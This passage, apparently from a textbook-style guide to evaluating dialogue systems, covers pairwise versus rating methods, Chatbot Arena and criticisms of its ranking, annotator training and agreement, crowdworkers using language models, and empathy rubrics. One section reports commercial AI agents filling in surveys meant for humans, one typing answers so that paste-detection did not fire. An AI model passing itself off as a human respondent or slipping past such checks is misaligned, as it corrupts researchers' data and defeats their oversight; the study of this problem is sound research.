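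They then compared seven chatbots and humans in all 28 possible pairs and found no cycles. Comparisons were sometimes more sensitive than earlier Likert ratings and sometimes less. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, comparisons found significant differences in engagingness for eight of ten pairs, and ratings for six. In get-to-know-you chats, comparisons found differences for three of nine pairs, and ratings for five.

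Comparisons showed differences between all nine pairs of chatbots when each chatbot talked to itself. This "self-chat" saves the work of having people talk to the chatbots, but its results can be misleading. One model narrowly beat three others when it chatted with people, but lost to every other model in self-chat because its conversations quickly degenerated.

Smith and colleagues compared five evaluation methods using versions of the chatbot BlenderBot. They paired the main version, which had 2.7 billion parameters, with one that could give shorter replies, a much smaller one, and one that hadn't been fine-tuned on dialogue. The table shows how often the main version won on the question of whom crowdworkers would prefer to talk to. For the two rating methods, they calculated win rates by repeatedly sampling each model's ratings and counting how often the main version scored higher.

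| Method | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between two whole conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choose between two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rate each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate the whole conversation from 1 to 5 | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No method was best for all three pairs. The researchers assumed that the main version was better and treated a higher win rate as a sign of sensitivity. This assumption is reasonable for the comparison with the model without dialogue training, whose replies made less sense. It is less certain for reply length, since a high win rate may only mean that people favour longer text when they see both versions together.

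### Single replies and whole conversations

These results conflict partly because systems can differ in single replies or in patterns that build up over a conversation. If an agent answers the student with "Autumn is my favourite season", anyone choosing the next reply will reject it, but someone reading two finished conversations may pay less attention to it. When people judged which speaker seemed more human, Smith and colleagues' main version beat the model without dialogue training 93% of the time if they chose turn by turn, but only 54% of the time if they compared whole conversations.

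Asking people to choose between two systems' replies at each turn is poorly suited to finding repetition. If an agent ends every message with "How does that make you feel?", each message may be fine, but ten in a row are tiresome. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation for both systems, so if people sometimes choose the other system's reply, the repetitive agent never produces a full conversation of its own.

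Win rates also depend on how evaluators combine turns. If a system has a 60% chance of winning each turn, and the turns are independent, it wins most of five turns in 68% of conversations. Smith and colleagues counted turns this way in the table, which makes the turn-by-turn win rates look larger without adding evidence. Whole-conversation ratings tended to follow the ratings of later replies more closely than those of earlier ones, so they may not reflect a bad start if the conversation ends well.

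### Chatbot Arena

The largest use of pairwise choice is Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and is now called Arena. A user types a message, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reports each strength on the scale

score = 400 × log₁₀(s) + constant

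A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties. The differences at the top are much smaller. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of Arena's weekly rankings, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for 16–22 November 2026 with 1527 points, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen joint 18th with 1490. Carbon should therefore beat Hydrogen only about 55% of the time.

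Telling such closely rated models apart takes many votes. When opponents are evenly matched, the 95% margin of error is roughly 680/√n points for n votes, or 22 points after 1,000 votes and 4 after 27,000. In September, IT之家 listed the top model at 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes and the runner-up at 1505 ± 4, effectively a tie.

#### Length and style

More votes don't remove a preference that voters share, such as a liking for long or heavily formatted answers. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that comparing replies side by side can strengthen the effect of length. The version of BlenderBot with longer replies won 74% to 82% of direct comparisons but only 55% to 58% when people rated each version separately. However, those were short replies from an old chatbot, and the longer ones may have been more useful.

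Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if voters had chosen between the two answers at random. It blames voters for rewarding answers that merely look impressive. But Surge AI sells human evaluation and competes with Arena, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and its staff may have wanted different things from an answer than the voters did.

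A clearer case came in April 2025, when Meta entered an experimental version of its model Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added the released version to the site and changed their rules.

Evaluators can adjust for length by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

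ln(odds that A beats B) = ln s_A − ln s_B + γ × (difference in length)

The strengths and γ, the advantage of extra length, are both estimated from the votes. Arena introduced such an adjustment for length and formatting in 2024. The adjustment can overcorrect, since a longer answer sometimes wins because it contains something useful. In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account.

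#### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most detailed criticism came from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed data covering two million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site. The paper found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta had tested 27 private versions before launching Llama 4.

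Choosing the best score from many versions of a model exaggerates the model's strength even if the versions are identical, because the highest score is usually one that chance has raised. With 1,000 votes per version, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of 27 scores would on average be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. With 27,000 votes per version, it would be only about 4 points too high.

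To test this on Arena, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena's operators replied that the margins of error overlapped, which is true but also supports the critics' point that luck alone can move a model several places.

The two sides differ much more on the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues gave two inconsistent estimates from simulations, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20. The operators objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

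The operators are right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck on the chosen version's score. If the versions really differ, choosing the best one also gives users a model they prefer. But fresh votes don't reveal the rejected versions' scores, and Willison, a software developer and blogger, argues that hiding those scores encourages companies to game the ranking.

Companies can also learn from the conversations their models take part in. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators replied that this test has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. The experiment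 still shows that training on Arena conversations can help a model on similar prompts, though the training brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

#### Arena in 2026

Arena adopted some of the critics' proposals. It now publishes a list of retired models and has released its ranking software. However, its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several anonymous versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version. If a developer then releases a tested model, its score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, which addresses lucky scores but not the secrecy about rejected versions.

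The site has become a large business. It raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). By mid-year it had collected more than 82 million votes, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports annualized revenue of $100 million eight months after Arena launched a paid evaluation service. If the companies it ranks are among its customers, Arena has a financial reason to please them, which makes it more important that outsiders can check its rankings.

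### Choosing a form

Comparing two models is most useful when nearly every reply is acceptable. In a 2023 study, Liu and colleagues tested four models one at a time, asking participants to mark appropriate replies as they chatted. Participants approved 83% to 94% of the replies, and the smallest model had the highest approval rate. When participants had to choose between two models' replies, they chose a larger model's over the smallest model's 61% to 39%. The researchers suspect that some people approved every reply in the single-model test.

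Forced choice also requires fewer turns. Liu and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two models would take 196 turns with a forced choice, but 667 if participants could approve both replies or neither. However, forced choice can exaggerate differences between equally good models, and it prevents participants from reporting that both replies are bad. People approved the first of two replies 55% of the time and the second 49% (some approved both), so evaluators should randomize the order, as this study did.

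The number of systems also affects the choice. Eight systems form 28 pairs, and twenty form 190. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't require people to compare every pair, and best-worst choice covers several systems at once, but people can compare only so many at a time. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026), counsellors judged eleven email subject lines written by language models. Ranking all eleven together was too hard, so they first sorted the lines into good, fair and poor, then ranked them within each group.

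Ratings seem to scale better than comparisons when annotators' standards stay the same, because each new system needs only its own set. If the standards shift, evaluators have to rate the old systems again. Comparing whole conversations requires people to chat with the systems first, but *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) notes that evaluators can reuse the same conversations in many pairs.

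A developer who needs to know why one system wins should collect written reasons or behaviour labels as well as votes. In the reasons Smith and colleagues collected, words such as "information" and "detailed" often appeared when the systems differed in reply length. Behaviour labels like those in ABC-Eval can show how often each fault occurs. To decide whether an agent is good enough to release, evaluators need ratings or criteria with a minimum standard, because one of two bad agents will still win a comparison.

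## Choosing, training and checking annotators

Whichever form of judgment evaluators choose, the scores also depend on who gives them. Suppose a team wants supportiveness scores for 400 conversations between an agent and distressed students. It has to recruit annotators, teach them the rubric and check whether they apply it carefully.

### Crowdworkers, trained annotators and experts

The choice of annotators depends on the question. Students can best judge whether a reply would comfort a student, but only someone who knows the university's rules can judge whether the advice about resits is correct. Trained annotators without special knowledge are suitable for rubrics that describe visible behaviour, such as the agent forgetting something the user said.

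Good agreement within a group of annotators doesn't show that the group is right for the task. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of automatic summaries in which crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with each other, and so did experts, but the two groups' scores were uncorrelated. Crowdworkers also tend to score empathy more generously than experts do.

Data quality also depends on the recruitment platform. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, released in April 2026, compared 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Companies with their own participant panels supplied better data than marketplaces that pass on other companies' participants, and they were also the cheapest once the researchers discarded poor responses. However, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports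 that the study was funded by Prolific, which itself sells access to participants.

### An annotation project from start to finish

A careful project runs roughly as follows:

1. **Draft.** Two team members score the same 50 replies alone, compare their scores and write guidelines that settle the differences. One may have counted "Does your department offer a resit?" as support and the other not.
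2. **Pilot.** People who had no part in the drafting score new replies from the written guidelines alone. If they disagree where the drafters agree, the drafters have probably settled something aloud and not written it down.
3. **Calibrate.** In a calibration session, the annotators score practice items separately and then discuss their differences. The team adds every ruling to the guidelines.
4. **Qualify.** Each annotator takes a test on unfamiliar items. ABC-Eval's edited practice conversations served as both training and test.
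5. **Hide check items.** The team mixes in conversations that any attentive reader would score low, or high.
6. **Annotate twice.** A second annotator independently scores a random share of the conversations, without knowing which.
7. **Watch for drift.** The same few conversations return every week or two. If an annotator's average for them falls from 3.4 to 2.9, that person has become stricter.
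8. **Settle disagreements.** Annotators correct plain mistakes, and a third person or a discussion decides the rest if the team needs a single label. The original scores stay on file.

Calibration has limits. Psychiatrists who judged chatbots' replies still disagreed widely after a 90-minute session.

Qualification tests have limits as well, because a short test partly selects people who score well by chance. Lee and colleagues tested ten crowdworkers on each of two sets of guidelines and kept those whose weighted kappa with the researchers exceeded 0.7, three people for one set and four for the other. On the main task, agreement among people who had passed the same test was only 0.09 to 0.58, depending on the guidelines and the quality being rated.

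A team can also end the drafting stage too early because of a lucky kappa score. Lee and colleagues estimated that a kappa from 50 items is accurate to about ±0.1. Suppose two annotators' true kappa is 0.65, and the team lets them stop as soon as they reach 0.70. They have about a 16% chance of passing on any one batch of 50 new items, but a 58% chance of passing at least once in five batches. The team should therefore report agreement from a new batch that the annotators score after the guidelines are final.

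### Why agreed scores can't measure agreement

An agreement coefficient estimates how closely annotators agree when they work separately. Once two annotators have discussed an item, each one's score reflects the other's opinion, so their agreement is little evidence about the rubric.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) gives a typical pair of agreement figures. Two researchers sorted survey answers by theme with an agreement coefficient of 0.65, then resolved their conflicts and reported "100% final agreement". Only the 0.65 indicates what agreement a third researcher with the same instructions might achieve, because the two reached 100% by discussing their differences.

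Scores that annotators settle on through discussion can still serve as gold labels. A team needs a column for each annotator's original score and another for the settled score, and has to compute agreement from the original scores.

Re-scoring the same items after a discussion causes a milder version of the problem. In Lee and colleagues' study, two pairs of researchers scored 50 replies, discussed their differences and scored the same 50 again in a new order, repeating this until their average kappa reached 0.7. Agreement dropped when they moved on to new replies. Four other pairs received new replies every round, and none reached 0.7 in five rounds. Lee and colleagues think repetition helped the researchers retain the rules, and the two pairs needed fewer repeats on their second batch. But people can remember what they decided about a particular reply, which would raise kappa without improving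 the rules.

### Common Law Annotations: agreement on different rules

Those six pairs took part in a larger experiment on how separate groups train themselves, with each pair acting as an independent research group. All received the same one-sentence definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, and scored replies to short dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5. The replies came from people and from chatbots of the time, such as GPT-3 and BlenderBot. After each batch of 50 replies, the partners met for half an hour. At the end, they scored 400 replies and wrote guidelines for crowdworkers.

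The title compares this process to common law, in which courts build up rules from precedents and the rules come to differ between countries. The groups' rules diverged in the same way. Group 1 judged information content by how specific a reply was to the conversation, while Group 2 counted sentences and checked facts. For humanlikeness, Groups 3 and 6 looked at the reply alone, so one that copied an earlier line word for word could score high. Groups 4 and 5 considered the conversation and scored such a reply low.

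Partners generally agreed more with each other than with members of other groups, and the crowdworkers who used their guidelines mostly followed the same pattern:

| Agreement between crowdworkers (kappa) | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both used Group 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both used Group 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One used Group 1's, the other Group 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
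| Groups 3 to 6, same guidelines (average) | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Groups 3 to 6, different guidelines (average) | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Having the same guidelines made little difference to how much two annotators in Groups 3 to 6 agreed on appropriateness. The groups had never spoken to each other, so they probably already shared an idea of what was appropriate. Much of the agreement on humanlikeness, however, came from the guidelines.

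The choice of guidelines changed how systems ranked. GPT-3's replies averaged 4.31 for information content under Group 4's guidelines, the highest of the ten sources of replies, but 2.77 under Group 3's, which tied for the lowest.

Training can therefore create agreement on a convention, and the convention that produces the most agreement may be a poor one. Crowdworkers with Group 4's guidelines agreed best on information content (0.54) and humanlikeness (0.56). But under those guidelines, a reply got top marks for humanlikeness if it made sense, stayed on topic and didn't repeat anything, which is close to a definition of relevance. The scores for the three qualities were then nearly the same. One version of BlenderBot averaged 3.16, 3.18 and 3.18 under Group 4's guidelines, but 3.42, 3.48 and 4.81 under Group 6's.

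The experiment was small, and all twelve researchers were co-authors of the paper, but it shows why high agreement within one team is weak evidence of validity. A convention does no harm if readers know the rule and the rule fits the purpose. A team can check the fit by comparing its scores with an outside measure, such as the students' own ratings.

### Ji and colleagues: deliberately bad chatbots as a check

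In 2022, Ji and colleagues published a method for getting reliable scores from crowdworkers without training them. Earlier competitions had asked crowdworkers to chat with dialogue systems and rate them, and at least one discarded the results because so many conversations were senseless or offensive.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each held six conversations on topics they chose, writing at least ten messages in each. After each conversation, they moved a slider from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree") for seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting." The other six covered whether the chatbot was fun, consistent, fluent, repetitive, obviously a machine and able to stay on topic.

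Five of the six chatbots were ordinary systems, and the sixth, in a random position, was deliberately bad. It answered with random lines from other dialogues, after the researchers had replaced some words in each with words from elsewhere. One reply was "I do not have a job. I have broken have a job."

The researchers then tested whether each worker had rated the bad chatbot significantly lower than the ordinary ones (p < 0.05), and removed every worker who hadn't. They reversed the scores for negative statements and standardised the rest of the data:

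standardised score = (rating − worker's average) / worker's standard deviation

A rating of 45 from a strict worker whose ratings average 30, with a standard deviation of 10, becomes a standardised score of 1.5. A rating of 90 from a lenient worker whose ratings average 60, with a standard deviation of 20, also becomes 1.5.

To see whether the results would repeat, they ran the whole study twice on ten systems, then a third time with a prescribed topic.

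| Run | Workers | Passed the check | Correlation of system scores with the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free topic, first run | 249 | 173 (69.5%) | – |
| Free topic, second run | 248 | 139 (56.0%) | 0.969 |
| Prescribed topic | 248 | 171 (69.0%) | 0.984 |

The systems' overall scores barely changed between runs, even though the share of careless workers changed. Correlations between pairs of workers who passed the check and had talked to the same chatbots clustered around 0.6 to 0.7. Among workers who failed, correlations were close to random.

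The correlation of 0.969 was easier to reach because the ten systems differed a lot in quality. Even so, some systems with neighbouring ranks changed places between runs, and the one in sixth place rose to fourth. Scores for how robotic a system seemed were less consistent between runs, correlating at 0.65. Standardising the scores made little difference, since the unstandardised scores already correlated at 0.959. Each run had well over a hundred workers, so differences in how harshly they scored had mostly averaged out.

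The check would also need updating today. Even a barely attentive worker can tell a fluent chatbot from scrambled words, so passing doesn't show that a worker can tell two good systems apart. A current version might use an agent that writes well but fails to account for the student working until six. A worker who uses a language model to do the rating would probably pass either version.

#### Consistency and agreement as filters

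The most durable idea in Ji and colleagues' study is to decide which workers to remove by comparing each worker's ratings only with that worker's other ratings. A worker could be stricter than everyone else, or prefer the chatbot that others disliked, and still pass by rating the broken chatbot lower than the rest.

Many projects instead remove people who disagree with the majority or with the researchers, as Lee and colleagues did. This removes careless workers, but also careful ones with a minority opinion. If most annotators think support means sympathy, the filter removes those who think it means practical help. The remaining annotators agree well because the team selected them for agreeing, so their agreement coefficient is misleadingly high.

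Fixed check items with known answers can also fail. Ji and colleagues warn that if the items are all good conversations, a worker can pass by giving everything a high score, and they have seen many workers try this.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

A crowdworker can paste a task into a chatbot and submit its answer, so the evaluator pays for human judgment but gets a language model's. If the evaluator later tests an LLM judge against these scores, the judge may look better than it is.

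#### How common it is

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) published the first measurement of language model use among crowd workers, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and ran the summaries through a classifier trained on this task to detect model-written text. It flagged 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries, depending on the confidence threshold. A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar rate on Prolific.

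Two studies from 2025 recorded what people typed and pasted. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined 928 Prolific participants, and Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy.

| When and where | Evidence | Share suspected |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023, Mechanical Turk | Classifier | 33–46% |
| July 2023, Prolific | Classifier | 33–35% |
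| May–July 2025, Prolific | Pasting or too few keystrokes, checked by hand | About 9% |
| July–August 2025, Prolific | Copying and pasting, or admission | 8% |
| July–August 2025, Mechanical Turk | Copying and pasting, or admission | 84% |

The lower figures for Prolific in 2025 don't prove that language model use has fallen, because the tasks differed. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious and easy to hand over to a model, while giving an opinion on drones is quick. The later methods also miss people who retype a model's answer. Stanford's business school reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used language models for some of their survey work, but the rate in any one survey could be much lower.

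The Mechanical Turk figure seems to reflect problems beyond chatbots. About 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

#### What helps

In the 2023 Prolific study, asking workers directly not to use a language model and showing the text as an image cut the estimated rate of use from 28% to 16%. However, among summaries that seemed to be written by humans, those by workers who had received the request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

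Researchers often rely on weak signs to detect language model use by crowdworkers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed language model use, 28 mentioned unusually fast work as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users tended to be slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Workers' own reports aren't dependable either. In 2023, only 11 of 31 workers with near-certain signs of use admitted it.

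Recording paste events works better for now, but software agents that fill in whole surveys could get around it. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents attempt their survey 90 times each. Gemini always refused, Claude finished 35 times and Perplexity 28. Claude typed its answers, which triggered no paste events. When the survey included a request for human answers only, Claude refused every time and Perplexity finished 7 of 30 attempts. In nearly all the completed surveys, the agents disclosed AI use when asked. A request for human answers and a direct question about AI use are therefore worth including, though they may not work if someone instructs an agent to lie.

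Estimates conflict on how many such agents already take part. The Prolific-funded study found suspected agents in 11% to 16% of Mechanical Turk responses and at most 1% elsewhere, and most of the suspected agents resembled old-fashioned scripted bots. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests on seven platforms, and between 6% and 41% of participants failed them, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Failing doesn't prove that an agent responded, since inattentive people can fail too. The political scientist Sean Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify Prolific's result because the company hasn't opened its detection tool to them.

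#### Ratings leave no text to inspect

It is hard to detect dialogue annotators who copy their ratings from a language model. They mostly click on numbers, so there is no writing style to examine and often no pasting to detect. Measuring agreement between annotators doesn't help, because two people who copy ratings from the same model will agree closely.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way around this. The evaluator has a language model rate the items too, then looks only at items to which it gave the same answer, say all the replies it called supportive. Within that set, each annotator's score is

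share of matches with a colleague on the same reply − share of matches on two different replies

An annotator who copies the model's answers marks every reply in the set "supportive". This annotator agrees with a colleague as often on different replies as on the same reply, and so scores about zero. Two attentive annotators who find the same few replies unsupportive score above zero, because both noticed something the model missed.

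The researchers tested this by replacing some annotators in real datasets with simulated cheaters. On a set of 10,461 comparisons between chatbots' answers, the method ranked a genuine annotator above a cheater 85% of the time, while plain agreement did so 65% of the time. The method works best when the evaluator correctly guesses which model the cheaters use, and some genuine annotators still scored below the cheaters. The cheaters in this comparison copied GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models. If a current model's ratings are closer to people's, attentive annotators will share less agreement beyond what the model's ratings explain, and the method will be worse at telling them from cheaters.

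Evaluators can also introduce the problem themselves by showing annotators a model's suggested label. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled subjective material with or without such suggestions. The suggestions made workers more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but didn't make them faster. Models scored much better against the labels made with suggestions.

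### Pay, fatigue and distressing material

Pay varies widely between studies. Ji and colleagues paid $0.99 for six conversations that took nearly seven minutes each, or about $1.50 an hour. Lee and colleagues paid $6.25 for 25 minutes of work, or $15 an hour. Some Mechanical Turk workers in the 2023 and 2025 studies used language models even though they earned around $15 an hour. None of these studies compared different rates for the same task, so they can't show whether higher pay improves the scores.

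Whether to pay workers is a separate decision from whether to keep their scores. Ji and colleagues could still pay workers whose data they removed. Seven of the 44 researchers who had noticed language model use withheld payment. Because the signs of such use are uncertain, some of the workers they didn't pay may have been honest.

There is little evidence on fatigue. Xu and Malkin expected respondents to use language models more in a ten-minute survey than in a five-minute one, but found less use in the longer survey (2% against 8%), and the difference was not significant. A ten-minute survey is too short to show much about fatigue in someone who reads conversations all day. A team can check for fatigue by giving each annotator the items in a different order and comparing scores from the start and end of a session.

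Conversations with distressed users may also upset the annotators who read them. None of the studies above measured this. A sensible minimum is to warn annotators before they accept the work and let them stop without losing pay.

### What to disclose

The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology, had authors at its 2023 conference complete a checklist, which Lee and colleagues reproduce in their paper. For work with human annotators, the checklist covers the full instructions, any warnings of risks, recruitment, pay, consent, ethics review, and the annotators' basic demographics.

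Those answers aren't enough for another team to repeat the work. The checklist's questions on annotators don't ask how many people the researchers removed, or whether they computed agreement before or after discussion. A fuller account would add:

- the exact question and scale, and the rulings from calibration sessions, which Lee and colleagues suggest recording
- the platform and dates, the training, and the number of annotators and items
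- the rule for removing annotators, how many it removed, and the results with and without them
- agreement on independent scores, and how the team settled disagreements
- steps to prevent or detect language model use, including any suggestions the team itself showed
- every annotator's individual scores, where consent allows, under a code instead of a name.

The number of workers excluded can change how a reader sees the result, but it is easy to leave out of a report. Ji and colleagues excluded 30% of workers in one run and 44% in an identical run, so a team that repeats the study and excludes 40% has no reason to think it did something wrong.

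## Scoring empathy

Even well-trained annotators will disagree if they use one word for different things, and "empathy" has at least three meanings. It can describe the speaker, the words, or the effect of the words on the recipient.

### Speaker, words and recipient

Suppose a friend writes to the student who failed the chemistry exam, "I'm so sorry. You worked hard for that, and it must hurt." Someone who calls this empathetic might mean that

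- the friend is an empathetic person, who readily notices and shares other people's feelings
- the message expresses sympathy and an understanding of the student's situation
- the student feels understood after reading it.

In *The empathy cycle*, Barrett-Lennard (1981) described empathy in counselling as a process in which the helper responds inwardly and expresses that response, and the other person receives it. Because something can be lost at each step, Barrett-Lennard expected measures taken at different steps to be "at best" moderately related.

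A transcript contains only the words. A reply such as "thanks, that helps" may hint at how the recipient felt, but people also write that to be polite. The transcript reveals even less about the speaker's character, and if the speaker is a language model, no transcript can show whether it feels anything at all.

A recent experiment suggests that a speaker's character poorly predicts how empathetic their words are. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) tested whether brief coaching helps people comfort others in writing. The 968 participants first completed two questionnaires about their own empathy. Each then had three text conversations with a language model that played someone in trouble, and an LLM judge scored what the participants wrote. The questionnaires explained at most 0.4% of the variation in those scores.

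Participants also misjudged their own messages. 87% reported that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the judge scored only 9% that high. Strictness alone would lower everyone's scores without hiding a relationship between those scores and the questionnaires, though the judge may have been too strict. A better objection is that people may try less hard to comfort a machine than a friend.

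### EPITOME's three questions

The best-known rubric for empathy in text scores only the empathy expressed in the words. Sharma, Miner and colleagues adapted it from scales for face-to-face therapy in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). They designed it for online forums, where a "seeker" posts about a problem and another user replies. They chose expressed empathy partly because asking people in distress to rate the replies they receive is difficult and ethically risky.

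The EPITOME framework has three questions. On each one, a reply scores 0 if it makes no attempt, 1 for a weak attempt and 2 for a strong one. The example replies below all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

| Quality | What the annotator asks | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Does the reply express or hint at warmth, compassion or concern? | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
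| Interpretations | Does it communicate an understanding of the seeker's experiences and feelings? | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Does it try to explore the seeker's experiences and feelings? | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

The friend's message to the student would probably score as follows:

- Emotional reactions: 2, because "I'm so sorry" states the feeling openly.
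- Interpretations: 2, because "it must hurt" names a feeling that the student hadn't put into words.
- Explorations: 0, because the message asks nothing.

That makes 4 out of 6. The reply about the resit would get 0. Its question is about the department's rules, and EPITOME counts a reply that offers only advice or facts as expressing no empathy.

This rule settles the earlier dispute between the annotator who looks for sympathy and the one who thinks a distressed student mostly needs to know what to do next. Annotators who learn the rule will agree that the resit reply scores 0. The student may still feel better understood by that reply, because the rule defines only what counts as expressed empathy.

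With enough training, people can apply these questions fairly consistently. Sharma and colleagues hired eight freelancers, talked them through the instructions by phone and gave them feedback on 50 to 100 posts each. Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators averaged 0.69, compared with about 0.60 in earlier work on empathy in face-to-face therapy. The freelancers then labelled just over 10,000 replies.

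### Experts, crowdworkers and models on the same conversations

A kappa of 0.69 among annotators trained by the same person doesn't show whether specialists would give the same scores. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, crowdworkers and language models on 200 conversations. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026, but the figures here are from the 2025 preprint.

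The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four collections and used the questions that belonged to each, 21 in all.

| Framework | Conversations | Questions | Crowd annotators per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats between crowdworkers about an emotional event | 3, on empathy, relevance and fluency, from 1 to 5 | 2 |
| EPITOME | A Reddit post and one reply | 3, from 0 to 2 | 1, a trained freelancer |
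| Perceived Empathy | An account of a difficult situation and one written reply | 9, such as whether the reply would make the person feel understood, from 1 to 7 | 2 to 4 |
| Lend an Ear | Longer chats in which a person comforts a language model with a problem at work | 6, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice, from 1 to 5 | 2 to 11 |

People wrote all the supportive replies. Three communication experts, all co-authors, each scored every conversation independently. Two were senior professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The language models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their prompt contained a guide to empathic communication and three examples that experts had scored.

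The main measure was weighted kappa, which counts large gaps between scores more heavily than small ones. The table shows results for eight of the 21 questions and the median across all 21. For the experts, it shows the median of the three pairs of experts. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini's scores and the crowd's average with the median of the three experts' scores.

| Question | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
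|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Feeling understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
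| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The preprint's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but its table of all the questions yields 0.33. Either way, the crowd was much further from the experts than Gemini was.

The medians are misleading in making Gemini look slightly better than an expert, because Gemini was compared with three experts' combined score, which is more reliable than one person's and so easier to match. If single experts agree with each other at 0.58, a fourth expert of the same quality should agree with the combined score at roughly 0.67. Gemini's 0.60 is slightly below that. The crowd's score was also an average on most questions, so the unreliability of individual annotators explains less of its disagreement with the experts.

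Gemini also tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 questions. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, concluded in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is."

That is generally true, but dismissing emotions is an important exception. The experts agreed moderately about when a supporter had dismissed someone's feelings, but Gemini's judgments mostly didn't match theirs. In another comparison of all three models with two styles of prompt, none scored above 0.14 on this question. A team could not have relied on these judges to find the replies most likely to hurt a distressed user. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, though, and current ones may do better.

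#### Observable acts and inferred understanding

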